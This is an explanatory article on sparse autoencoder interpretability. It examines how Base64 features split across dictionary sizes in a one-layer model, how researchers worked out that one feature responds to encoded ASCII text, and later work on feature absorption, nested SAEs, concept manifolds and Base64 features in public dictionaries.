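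The conjecture would also explain a second oddity in the small dictionaries. Some of their features fire on one token, such as a P at the start of a word, wherever it appears. The team found this strange because the model could learn what usually follows a token without using its MLP block. In larger dictionaries they found many P features, each for a different context and with different effects on the output, so the single P feature was apparently a blend of these.

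Finer features often differ in what they predict, as the letter and digit features do. The smallest dictionary has a feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing, which promotes general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". A counterpart in the dictionary of 16,384 features fires on "the" in writing about machine learning and promotes "dataset" and "classifier". In the mathematical and scientific examples, however, features from one dictionary both split and merge to form those of the next, so the refinement doesn't always follow a tree.

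If the conjecture is right, researchers don't need to find a single correct dictionary size, because each size shows the same features at a different resolution. They could use a small dictionary as an overview of a large model, then look more closely at the parts that interest them. In the interview with Patel, Bricken described how to search for knowledge of anthrax this way. Researchers would find the broad direction for biology in a coarse dictionary, which takes little compute to train, and then train a finer dictionary only on activations near that direction. The plan depends on the anthrax feature lying close to the biology feature, which Bricken expected but had not yet tested.

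The team was less sure of the conjecture than this suggests, and elsewhere in the paper they allow that some features may be continuous ranges with no natural division into parts, in which case there would be no correct number to find. The clusters also have another possible explanation. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues that split features may be combinations of simpler ones, such as "the" together with "mathematical writing". Combinations that share a component point in similar directions, so they would form the same kind of cluster even if the model had no separate feature for each.

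## How did researchers work out what the third feature responds to?

The letter and digit features each follow a rule that a person can see in the text, but the remaining Base64 feature, A/1/1544, did not seem to follow one. In the thread about the paper, thebasepoint recalled that it appeared to fire "kind of randomly" on some Base64 strings and not on others. Bricken and colleagues concluded that it responds to Base64 that encodes ASCII text. ASCII assigns numbers from 0 to 127 to English letters, digits, punctuation marks and control characters such as tabs and line breaks.

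### The clue

Brian Chen, who had built the team's interface for browsing features, noticed that A/1/1544 fired strongly on ICAg, the Base64 encoding of three spaces. The paper describes the clue as the token ICAgICAg, which is ICAg repeated and encodes six spaces.

Long runs of spaces are common in computer code because programmers use them to indent lines. Base64 encodes every three-byte group that falls entirely inside such a run as ICAg. A run of eight spaces always contains at least two of these groups in a row, whatever comes before it, so its encoding always includes ICAgICAg. This is probably why the string is frequent enough to have its own token. Anyone who recognises the string also has reason to suspect that the rest of the example is indented text.

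Chen then ran the examples on which the feature fired through a Base64 decoder. According to thebasepoint, every one decoded cleanly into plain text, usually snippets of code. The paper says that the feature's top examples contain substrings that decode as ASCII, while none of the top examples for the letter and digit features do. This is a weaker claim, since an example could contain a readable substring without being readable as a whole. The paper's version is safer to rely on because the thread is an informal retelling.

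Trenton Bricken told the story again in the 2024 interview with Patel, crediting a colleague who "clearly knows way too much about Base64". He said that the team took "a little while" to understand the feature, and offered it as an example of how alien a language model can be. Patel asked in reply what happens when nobody has the right specialist knowledge. In his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken repeats the paper's account with the same evidence. He writes in the text that the feature "seems to respond" to ASCII-decodable Base64 strings, but in one caption he makes the slightly stronger claim that it is "specific to" them.

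### Where to start decoding

Checking whether a string encodes text is harder than it sounds, because a decoder has to know where each group of four characters begins. An example taken from the middle of a document may start partway through a group. The word "return", for instance, encodes as cmV0dXJu. Here is what a decoder produces from the first four characters it reads, depending on where it starts:

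| Starting character | Group | Decoded bytes | Printable characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | cmV0 | 114, 101, 116 | ret |
| m | mV0d | 153, 93, 29 | ] |
| V | V0dX | 87, 71, 87 | WGW |
| 0 | 0dXJ | 209, 213, 201 | none |

Only the first starting point recovers the original word. Bricken and colleagues therefore chose, for each example, the substring that decoded to the most printable ASCII characters. These are the 95 characters with codes 32 to 126, which include the space but not control characters.

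Without this kind of search, the team would have missed encoded text whenever an example began in the wrong place. But the search also makes every string look more readable than it is, because it keeps the best of many attempts. For example, the WGW in the table is printable but unrelated to the encoded text.

### How often random strings decode by chance

We can calculate how much the search could have misled the team. A random byte has 256 possible values and 95 of them are printable, so the probability that a random group of four Base64 characters decodes to three printable ones is

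(95/256)³ ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. (If tabs and line breaks count as readable too, it is 5.6%.) For six groups in a row, the probability is 0.051⁶, or about 2 in 100 million.

But a search can start at any character, so a long string has many chances to contain a printable run. The last column below gives the average number of starting points in a random 200-character string from which decoding would produce a printable run of at least the given length.

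| Length of printable run | Probability from a given start | Average number in 200 random characters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 in 383 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 in 7,500 | 0.025 |
| 18 | 1 in 56 million | 0.000003 |

A readable run of three characters is therefore not evidence, and a run of six is weak evidence. A run of 18 would be almost impossible by chance, even with the search. The paper's description of the method gives no minimum length. If the examples decoded to recognisable snippets of code, as thebasepoint reports, they must have been much longer than chance could explain.

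The team also looked at the top examples for the letter and digit features. If the search tended to make random strings look like encoded text, it should have done so for those features as well. Only the examples for A/1/1544 decoded to text, so the search alone can't explain the result.

So the strings on which A/1/1544 fires most strongly almost certainly encode text, but it is less clear what the feature responds to within them. A feature that fired only on the token ICAgICAg would have top examples that nearly all decode into indented code, because hardly anything else produces that token, so decoding them would give the same clean results that Chen saw. A/1/1544 seems to be broader than this, since the paper says only that it responds "particularly" to the token. But the decoded examples don't show whether it responds to encoded text in general or to a modest set of fragments that are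 common in encoded code.

### What is visible without decoding

A feature could pick out encoded text without any decoding, because the encoding preserves some of the structure of ASCII. Every ASCII number is below 128, so the first of the eight bits in its byte is always zero. When the encoder regroups three such bytes into four sets of six bits, the three zeros always land in the same places:

0····· ··0··· ····0· ······

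Each zero rules out half of the 64 possible values for its character. Looking up the remaining values in the table that Josefsson gives for the standard yields these restrictions:

| Position in the group | Characters that ASCII text can produce |
|---|---|
| First | A–Z, a–f |
| Second | A–H, Q–X, g–n, w–z, 0–3 |
| Third | A, B, E, F, I, J, M, N, Q, R, U, V, Y, Z, c, d, g, h, k, l, o, p, s, t, w, x, 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 |
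| Fourth | any |

A group decodes to ASCII if and only if its first three characters are in these sets, which happens for one random group in eight. A person who knew the sets and where the groups begin could identify encoded ASCII by eye. thebasepoint illustrates Base64 with dQw4w9WgXcQ, an identifier from a YouTube link. The first three characters of its first group, dQw4, are all in the sets, but its second group begins with w, which encoded ASCII never has in that position.

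Readable text is more restricted than ASCII as a whole. Its groups can't begin with A, B, E, F, G or H, because those letters would require control characters other than the tab and line breaks. + and / can appear only in the fourth position, when the third of the three encoded characters is >, ~ or ?. They make up one in 32 characters of a random Base64 string but are almost absent from encoded English prose.

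Lowercase words leave even stronger patterns. A group that encodes three lowercase letters always begins with Y, Z or one of the letters a to e, and its second character is always G, H, W, X, m, n, 2 or 3. Both halves of cmV0dXJu fit this pattern. People who work with web data also recognize some longer fragments, such as eyJ, which begins the encoded form of any string that starts with an opening brace, a quotation mark and a letter.

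Josefsson warns of this property in the standard's security notes, saying that encoded text has a "characteristic probability distribution" that could help a codebreaker. Language models learn to predict text from such regularities. Certain tokens are much more common in Base64 that encodes text than in Base64 that encodes images or keys, and after one of them, more of the same kind are likely to follow. A feature that fires on these tokens, perhaps partly in response to earlier tokens in the string, would improve the model's predictions and look to a reviewer like a feature for encoded text.

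This is probably what A/1/1544 does. To apply the restrictions exactly, the model would have to track where each group of four begins, across tokens of different lengths, which seems difficult for a model with a single layer. Recovering the encoded words would be harder still and would bring little benefit, since the feature can only affect which token the model predicts next, and common fragments already carry much of the information needed for that.

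"Responds to Base64 that encodes text" may therefore be a good description of where the feature fires, even if no part of the model decodes the text. The paper claims only that the model distinguishes between kinds of Base64 string, not that it reads the encoded text.

### What the interpretation required

The decoding itself takes a few seconds with ordinary software. Getting to the point of trying it took more:

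- Someone had to recognise ICAg as three spaces, though nothing about its appearance suggests them.
- They had to know that Base64 works in groups of four, since otherwise a failed decoding could have looked like evidence against the idea.
- They needed a decoder, and a collection of the feature's examples to run through it.
- They had to suspect that the feature followed some rule in the first place.

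Bricken and colleagues had reason to keep investigating A/1/1544 because of their experience with other features. Countless features had looked like bugs, thebasepoint writes, and nearly all of them made sense after careful inspection. Still, a reviewer who saw A/1/1544 firing on some random-looking strings and not others could reasonably have dismissed it as noise, since some features in the dictionary do seem to be meaningless. The team set aside 292 of the 4,096 features, not including A/1/1544, because they were active on fewer than one example in a million and had other unusual properties. They regard such features as an artefact of training and could interpret almost none of them.

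Luck also helped, because the token that activated the feature most strongly was one of the few pieces of Base64 that a programmer might recognize on sight. If it had been dHVy, which encodes the "tur" in "return" when a space comes before the word, even an expert might not have noticed anything.

The SAE isolated the feature without anyone specifying the distinction in advance, so researchers needed specialist knowledge only to interpret it. Bricken and colleagues point out that many interpretability methods look for things researchers already expect to find, and they doubt anyone would have expected a model to separate kinds of Base64.

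### Checks that the team did not report

There is much less evidence for A/1/1544 than for the letter feature, A/1/2357. The paper gives no proxy score for it, no breakdown of its weaker activations, no comparison with single neurons and no counterpart in the second model. The interpretation is based on the examples that activate the feature most strongly, and looking only at those can miss other meanings.

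A proxy would be fairly easy to write. The one for A/1/2357 compares random Base64 with ordinary text, which would be little use here because the question is which Base64 strings the feature prefers. A better score for a string *s* would be

log( P(*s* | Base64 of text) / P(*s* | Base64 of random bytes) ).

A researcher could estimate the numerator by encoding a large collection of documents and counting how often each token appears. If the score correlated with the feature's activation on Base64 strings, including weak activations, there would be evidence for the interpretation beyond the top examples.

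The logit weights offer another check. The paper says that all three Base64 features predict tokens such as zf, mF and Gp, but it compares the weights in detail only for letters and digits. In encoded text, mF should be much more common than zf. The strings "var", "name" and "false" all produce mF when they fall at the start of a group, as in dmFy for "var". In encoded printable text, zf can occur only where a 3 or an s comes just before a |, } or ~ and a group boundary falls between them. A feature that helps the model predict encoded text should therefore favour mF over zf more than the letter feature does. The team's online interface gives logit weights and ablation results for every feature, so the data for this comparison already exist.

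### A test with synthetic strings

Bricken and colleagues write that a good interpretation should hold on diverse data, possibly including synthetic examples made to test it. Base64 suits this kind of testing because a researcher can produce unlimited strings with known contents. In real encoded code, familiar fragments and readable contents usually occur together, but synthetic strings can separate them.

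| Test string | Familiar fragments | Decodes to printable text |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded source code | yes | yes |
| The tokens of encoded source code, in random order | yes | only in short stretches |
| Encoded random printable characters | few | yes |
| Encoded random bytes | few | only in short stretches |

Shuffling the tokens breaks the decoding because the tokens vary in length, so the groups of four characters no longer line up. The researcher would feed the shuffled tokens directly to the model to stop the tokenizer from merging them in new ways. The source code should also contain few long runs of spaces, since ICAgICAg still decodes to six spaces whenever it lands at the start of a group.

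If A/1/1544 responds to familiar fragments, it should fire about as often on the shuffled tokens as on the real encoded code, and rarely on the encoded random characters. If it responds to ASCII as such, it should fire about as often on the encoded random characters as on the real encoded code, and rarely on the shuffled tokens. A feature that fired only on the real encoded code would depend on longer sequences, such as whole keywords. The letter feature should fire on all four kinds of string, because it is supposed to respond to Base64 whatever the contents.

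A strong response to encoded random characters would need one more control, because encoding ASCII also changes how often each Base64 character appears. Shuffling the individual characters of those strings would preserve these frequencies but remove the restrictions on where each character can appear. If the feature still fired, it would be responding to the frequencies alone.

Even a feature that passed this control might not involve decoding, because the restrictions on position are enough to identify ASCII. Evidence of decoding would have to come from a response to the contents themselves. The same word takes three quite different forms in Base64, depending on where it falls in the input:

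| Text | Base64 |
|---|---|
| "return" | cmV0dXJu |
| "return" after one space | IHJldHVybg== |
| "return" after two spaces | ICByZXR1cm4= |

If a feature fired on all three forms of one word, and not on other words, that would be some evidence that the model had recovered the word. However, the model could have memorised three separate patterns for a word as common in code as "return". The test would be more convincing with words that appear often in plain text but almost never in Base64, because the model would have had little chance to memorise their encoded forms.

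## Do the finer features reflect the model or the dictionary?

The model may have separate representations for Base64 letters, Base64 digits and encoded text, which the smallest dictionary was too coarse to show. Or it may have something simpler, such as one direction for Base64 with small adjustments, which the SAE split into three because that lowered its loss. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description. Later work suggests that the differences between the three features probably come from the model, while the SAE's training largely determines how many features there are and where the boundaries between them fall.

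### Effects on predictions

The finer features differ in what they predict. For example, the digit feature gives low weights to further digits. Bricken and colleagues argue that these differences in prediction must come from the model, because SAE training does not reward them.

The logit weights are good evidence that the model treats letters and digits differently, but they don't show that it has two separate features. In a one-layer model, the effects of features on the logits add up almost linearly, so the total effect on a token's logit is nearly the same however the SAE divides the activation. A dictionary with one feature for all Base64 and another that only lowers the logits of digits after a lone digit could give the same predictions as the two features found.

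### Random-weight controls

An SAE could find interpretable features even in an untrained model, because activations also reflect patterns in the text. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their trained model and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as code, and the team could not interpret them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

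The digit feature doesn't resemble either group, because it covers many tokens and depends on the context. A/1/1544 is less clear. It too seemed to fire on an arbitrary part of a familiar context until someone recognised ICAg. A shuffled model could also have a single-token feature for ICAgICAg, and that feature would pass the decoding test. A fairer control would run the same decoder on the examples for every shuffled-model feature that fires on Base64.

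*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each SAE, a language model described 100 features, then used each description to judge which marked tokens really activated the feature. In many settings, features from randomised models scored about as well as features from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with the 2023 result.

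A random network still preserves information about which token it was given, and a description like "the word file" is easy to confirm. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. The randomised models' features also tended to fire on only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

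In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They kept either the feature directions or the encoder at or near random starting values. The resulting SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72. Their reconstructions were somewhat worse, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%.

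They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four recent SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them the most common ones. The test did not include the plain L1 design from 2023, so these percentages may not apply to it. Still, good reconstruction and readable features don't guarantee that an SAE has found the model's own directions. The risk is greater for finer features because they are rarer.

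The evidence for the letter feature includes ablation and pinning tests as well as where it fires. A randomised model could not pass these tests because its predictions are already poor. However, SAEs with near-random directions did well on the editing test, so even a sensible effect on the output doesn't prove that a feature's exact direction is right.

### Feature absorption

A larger dictionary can also make the broad features it keeps less reliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes feature absorption, in which a broad feature fails to fire on cases it should cover because a narrower feature fires instead.

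Researchers gave Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier (a probe) on the model's activations and found the SAE feature most similar to it. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the tokens it fires on that start with S) and recall (the share of the tokens starting with S that it fires on). The feature does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can give its first letter. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

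The direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 does on other S words, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. When the team removed the probe's direction from the feature before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. The feature for "short" had therefore absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

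The L1 penalty favours absorption for the same reason it favours splitting. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, rebuilding their sum takes a total strength of 2 with two features, but only √2 (about 1.41) with one feature along the diagonal.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an SAE trained on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged their two directions for those cases, and the broader feature stopped firing on them. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs.

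### Is the letter feature's silence on digits a gap?

If A/1/2357 is a Base64 feature, it misses single digits, and the digit feature seems to have absorbed them. The digit feature promotes largely the same Base64 tokens, so it must carry much of what the two share. Their encoder and decoder directions are also consistent with absorption. In the artificial example, the merged feature and the broad one have similar decoder directions but quite different encoder directions. The encoder directions of the Base64 features are also less alike than their decoder directions, although Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption may not be the only cause of such a mismatch.

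By their standard, though, the Base64 case is probably ordinary splitting. They found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L", and did not consider this a problem because a person can easily identify both. They count a case as absorption only if the probe recognises a token, none of the split features activates on it, and ablation shows that another feature supplies the missing information. The three Base64 features together seem to cover everything that A/0/45 covered, so the number of such cases would probably be close to zero. "Letters but not digits" is also a simple rule, whereas nothing about the word "short" explains why a feature for tokens starting with S should fail to activate on it.

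The token ICAgICAg would be a better test for absorption. If A/1/2357 does not fire on it but A/1/1544 does, the case resembles "short", where a general feature fails to fire on a token and a more specialised feature fires instead. The encoded-text feature could then exist partly because of a few very common tokens. If both features fire, A/1/1544 has not absorbed the token.

### Comparing dictionaries

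In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite the Base64 split as a challenge to the idea that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken into smaller ones).

To test completeness they used a method called stitching, which moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, give detailed results for two dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 features. They matched each feature in the larger dictionary to the one in the smaller with the most similar direction:

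| Highest cosine similarity | Features | Lowered the error when added | Raised the error when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Features in the first row mostly carry information that the smaller dictionary lacks. For example, one that responds to the phrase "make sure" has no close counterpart among the smaller dictionary's 768 features. Most features in the second row repeat information that the smaller dictionary already has, so adding them counts it twice, but they can replace their counterparts. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that the threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, and the 281 exceptions show that the groups are not cleanly separated.

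The same method could compare A/0/45 with the three features that replaced it. If swapping in the three lowers the error on Base64, they capture detail that the single feature missed. But that detail might not divide naturally into three. Leask and colleagues found that some features in larger dictionaries resemble several features from smaller ones at once, and explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so that only one fires. This is sparser but adds no information. The digit feature could likewise be a combination of "Base64" and "lone digit".

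To break such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It described each of 49,152 GPT-2 small features as a combination of about four parts from a shared set of 2,304. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, German, astronomy and words that start with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

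This is good evidence that many features have a common structure, but the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A meta-SAE also has its own size and sparsity setting, so its parts are no more clearly atomic than the features they describe. Leask and colleagues say they have not found canonical units and are unsure whether any exist. They advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

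In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. They found that dictionaries of about 131,000 features had only 30% of their features in common. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a full list of what the model uses.

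SAEs with an L1 penalty, like the one from 2023, were more stable. The letter feature also has a close counterpart in a separately trained model, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some matches are poor because the two dictionaries split features differently. Searching for counterparts of the digit and encoded-text features would show whether the three-way split recurs.

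### Nested dictionaries

Some researchers who defend SAEs accept that splitting and absorption are faults, but blame the training objective. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* proposes training several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest must reconstruct the activations using only its own features, so those features must be broad. Larger dictionaries keep them and add more specific ones.

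The earlier example of two arrows 30 degrees apart shows the effect. Suppose the small dictionary has room for only one Base64 feature, which is listed first in each row below. The nested loss adds the small dictionary's loss to the large one's.

| First feature | Features added in the large dictionary | Ordinary loss | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | Digits | 0.098 | 0.646 |
| All Base64 | Two small corrections | 0.118 | 0.279 |

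Separate letter and digit features give a higher nested loss than a shared feature, because with separate features the small dictionary can't represent digits at all.

In tests on Gemma 2 2B, nested training cut the absorption rate on the first-letter task from 0.49 to 0.05. The nested SAE needed an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for the ordinary SAE. It explained slightly less of the variance (70% versus 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

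A nested SAE trained on the 2023 model might well keep a single feature for all Base64. But its loss favors broad features just as the ordinary loss favors narrow ones, so finding such a feature would be weak evidence that the model has it. Nested training also doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. The strong results on absorption make nested SAEs a better tool for finding broad concepts, but they don't show which concepts the model uses.

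### Continuous families

Another defence of SAEs is that they describe the activations well enough, and that researchers go wrong by interpreting each feature on its own. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days, years, colours and temperatures along smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. Moving the activations along a manifold changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the manifold's shape affects what the model does.

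An SAE can represent a manifold with a few features that fire together and act like coordinates, or it can tile the manifold with features that each cover a small region. The SAEs in the study fell between these two, with many partly redundant features. Among the features for years, some fired on a particular final digit and others on the decade. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains several negative results about SAEs. There are many equally good ways to tile the same curve, so two training runs can give different features without either being wrong.

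Tiling could still waste much of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold, and tiling it with more latents always kept lowering the loss. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million distinct features.

A Base64 string can resemble encoded text to varying degrees, so A/1/1544 might cover one end of a continuous scale, and some of the extra Base64 features in the 16,384-feature dictionary might cover other parts of it. Letters and digits don't seem to lie on such a scale, since a character is either one or the other.

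Bhalla and colleagues recommend grouping features by whether they fire together. Features that act as coordinates tend to fire on the same tokens, while features that tile a manifold tend not to. In their tests, similarity between decoder directions, the basis of the 2023 map of Base64 clusters, recovered known groups poorly. Counting how often the Base64 features fire together would be informative, but it could not distinguish features that tile a curve from features that represent distinct categories, because neither kind tends to fire together.

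### A measurement that would decide

The most direct test would use the model's MLP activations without an SAE. A researcher would generate random Base64, record the activations, and subtract their average on letters from their average on single digits. They would then repeat this for hexadecimal strings and ordinary serial numbers, where the tokenizer also prevents a digit from following a lone digit.

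If the differences all point in nearly the same direction, the model combines a representation of Base64 with a general one for lone digits, and the dictionary merged them into A/1/2364. If the Base64 difference has its own direction, the model represents digits in Base64 separately, and the larger dictionary revealed this. Because the tokens are the same, the differences would agree somewhat even without any learning, so the shuffled model should provide the baseline.

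The researcher would also need to check predictions, perhaps by adding the hexadecimal difference to the activations on a Base64 letter and seeing whether digit scores fall as much as they do with the Base64 difference. A shared direction seems more likely, because the rule about lone digits applies to all text and a model this small has little capacity to learn it separately for each context.

For encoded text, the comparison should use a single token, such as mF, in strings that encode text and in strings that encode random bytes. The researcher would place each activation on the line between the two averages:

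| Pattern on the line | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Two separate clusters | The model distinguishes encoded text from other Base64 |
| A continuous spread, with encoded text towards one end | The model tracks a degree of resemblance, and the dictionary set the boundary |
| Complete overlap | A/1/1544 responds to which tokens appear, not to their context |

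## In which other models and encodings do such features appear?

Bricken and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the Base64 features were an accident of one model or one SAE. Anthropic had already found a Base64 neuron in models of a different design. Public dictionaries for much larger models also contain features with Base64 in their labels, though there is much less evidence about what those features respond to.

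### A second one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues looked for a counterpart to A/1/2357 in the separately trained model B by comparing that feature's activations on about 41 million tokens with those of every feature in the matching dictionary. The best match was B/1/2165, with a correlation of 0.85. It is also highly specific to Base64, and its logit weights have a second peak made up of Base64 tokens.

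The team compared activations because logit weights can be misleading. For example, both models have a feature that fires in citations on "pone", an abbreviation for a scientific journal. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and their weights on other tokens hardly matter because those tokens are already implausible there.

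A correlation of 0.85 is well above the median of 0.72, but it is the lowest of the four features the team studied in detail. The Arabic feature reached 0.91, and the DNA and Hebrew features reached 0.92. The two dictionaries may divide Base64 differently. Suppose B/1/2165 fires on every Base64 token, while A/1/2357 fires on all of them except lone digits. Lone digits make up about one in nine characters in a random string, so if tokens average two characters, about two in nine tokens are lone digits. The approximate formula for on-off signals then gives a correlation of √(7/9), or 0.88. The correlation of 0.85 is therefore good evidence that both models have a Base64 feature, but not that both dictionaries separate letters from digits.

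Individual neurons recur much less often. When the team matched the neurons of the two models in the same way, the median correlation was 0.46. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares five GPT-2 models trained from different starting weights and finds that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activate on the same inputs across models. A researcher who compares models neuron by neuron could therefore miss a representation the models share.

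### The Base64 neuron in SoLU models

Anthropic's earlier models provide better evidence than a comparison of two models with the same design and training text. They used somewhat different training text and replaced ReLU with SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret. In a one-layer SoLU model, a single neuron appeared to fire on Base64. It raised the scores of random-looking fragments in mixed case and lowered those of common English words. Both designs apparently led to a representation of Base64, but no single neuron in the 2023 model played this role.

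The SoLU models also had neurons for hexadecimal and for text in capital letters, and the 512-feature dictionary has a feature for each. However, researchers identified the SoLU neurons mainly from the examples that activated them most strongly. The Base64 neuron's effect on the logits supports their interpretation, but the neuron may also have responded weakly to unrelated text.

In larger SoLU models, the hexadecimal neuron seemed to split into neurons for particular characters, such as a 3 in hexadecimal. Since these are the model's own neurons, an SAE's loss can't explain the split. This differs slightly from the Base64 split, which occurred as the dictionary grew rather than the model.

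Bricken and colleagues found the Base64 feature so consistently that they began using it to debug new dictionaries. If a dictionary lacked the feature, something had probably gone wrong in training. This suggests that the feature is very common, but it also makes later dictionaries weaker evidence of that, because if researchers correct or discard every run without the feature, all the runs they keep will have it. The team does not report how many runs lacked it.

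### Hexadecimal

Hexadecimal represents each byte as two characters from a set of 16, all of which are also Base64 characters. The Base64 proxy confused the two encodings, but the SAE separated them even in the smallest dictionary, where A/0/45 fires on Base64 and A/0/119 on hexadecimal.

Telling these kinds of string apart helps the model predict their characters much better. The table gives the number of bits needed to predict each character of a random string once the model has identified the kind of string. It includes DNA sequences, whose four letters are also Base64 characters.

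| Kind of string | Possible characters | Bits per character | Main feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 4 | 2 | A/1/2937 |
| Hexadecimal | 16 | 4 | A/1/3817 |
| Base64 | 64 | 6 | A/1/2357 |

If a model treated hexadecimal as Base64, its loss would be two bits higher per character. Knowing that another digit never follows a lone digit lowers the loss by only about 0.25 bits, and only after lone digits. This may explain why 512 features are enough to separate hexadecimal from Base64 but not Base64 letters from Base64 digits. The model's activations for two kinds of text need to differ more if its predictions after them must be very different.

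It takes only a few characters to tell Base64 from hexadecimal. Three-quarters of Base64 characters never occur in hexadecimal, so the chance that three random Base64 characters would all also be valid hexadecimal is 1 in 64. Each character from hexadecimal's set of 16 multiplies the odds in favour of hexadecimal by four, so five in a row multiply them by about 1,000.

The DNA feature seems to need some evidence of this kind. Bricken and colleagues observed that it may not fire on the first few tokens of a sequence but is the only active feature by the end of a long one.

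### Characters split into bytes

The same dictionaries contain features for UTF-8, the encoding computers usually use to store text. UTF-8 uses one byte for each ASCII character and two to four bytes for any other. The tokenizer has single tokens for some non-ASCII characters, but splits many others into two or more tokens, each containing only part of the character.

The Arabic letter ث, for instance, has the Unicode number 1,579, or 11000101011 in binary. UTF-8 puts the first five bits in one byte and the last six in another, and adds a marker to the front of each:

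**110**11000 **10**101011

These bytes are D8 and AB in hexadecimal, and the tokenizer gives each its own token. The main Arabic feature, A/1/3450, typically fires only on the last token of a split character, while A/1/3399 fires on the first. Hebrew has a similar pair of features. Most Hebrew letters begin with the byte D7, and A/1/1016 fires on that byte and predicts the bytes that can complete a letter.

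Pairs like these can keep the model writing in a script. In Tamil, one feature fires on the first part of a character and promotes possible endings. The other fires on endings and promotes the beginning of another character. In Chinese, one feature also fires on beginnings and predicts endings, but many common characters have their own tokens, so the other fires on both endings and complete characters, since either can come before a new character. Bricken and colleagues compare such systems to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states.

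Like the Base64 digit feature, the Unicode pairs depend on how the tokenizer splits text. If the tokenizer never split Arabic letters, a feature that fires on half a letter would serve no purpose.

Unlike Base64, UTF-8 marks the position of every byte within a character. The first byte of a two-byte character starts with the bits 110 and the second with 10, so a model can learn from the token alone whether it is at the beginning or the end of a character. Most Base64 characters can occur anywhere in a group of four, and none of the three Base64 features that the team describes tracks the position within a group.

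### Base64 labels in public dictionaries

Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries from many research groups, is the easiest place to look for such features in larger models. Its page for each feature shows one or more labels written by a language model, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and the tokens whose scores it raises and lowers most. The features below come from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma models. The Gemma 3 features are from a collection released with Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

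| Model | Layer | Features in dictionary | Automatic label | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 131,000 | references to base64 encoding | 0.001% of tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11 | 131,000 | long Base64 data, especially embedded images | 0.010% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34 | 131,000 | base64 encoding | 0.031% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 16,000 | base64 encoding | 0.001% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 262,000 | Base64 encoded strings | 0.001% |
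| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 65,000 | base64 and hex strings | 0.069% |

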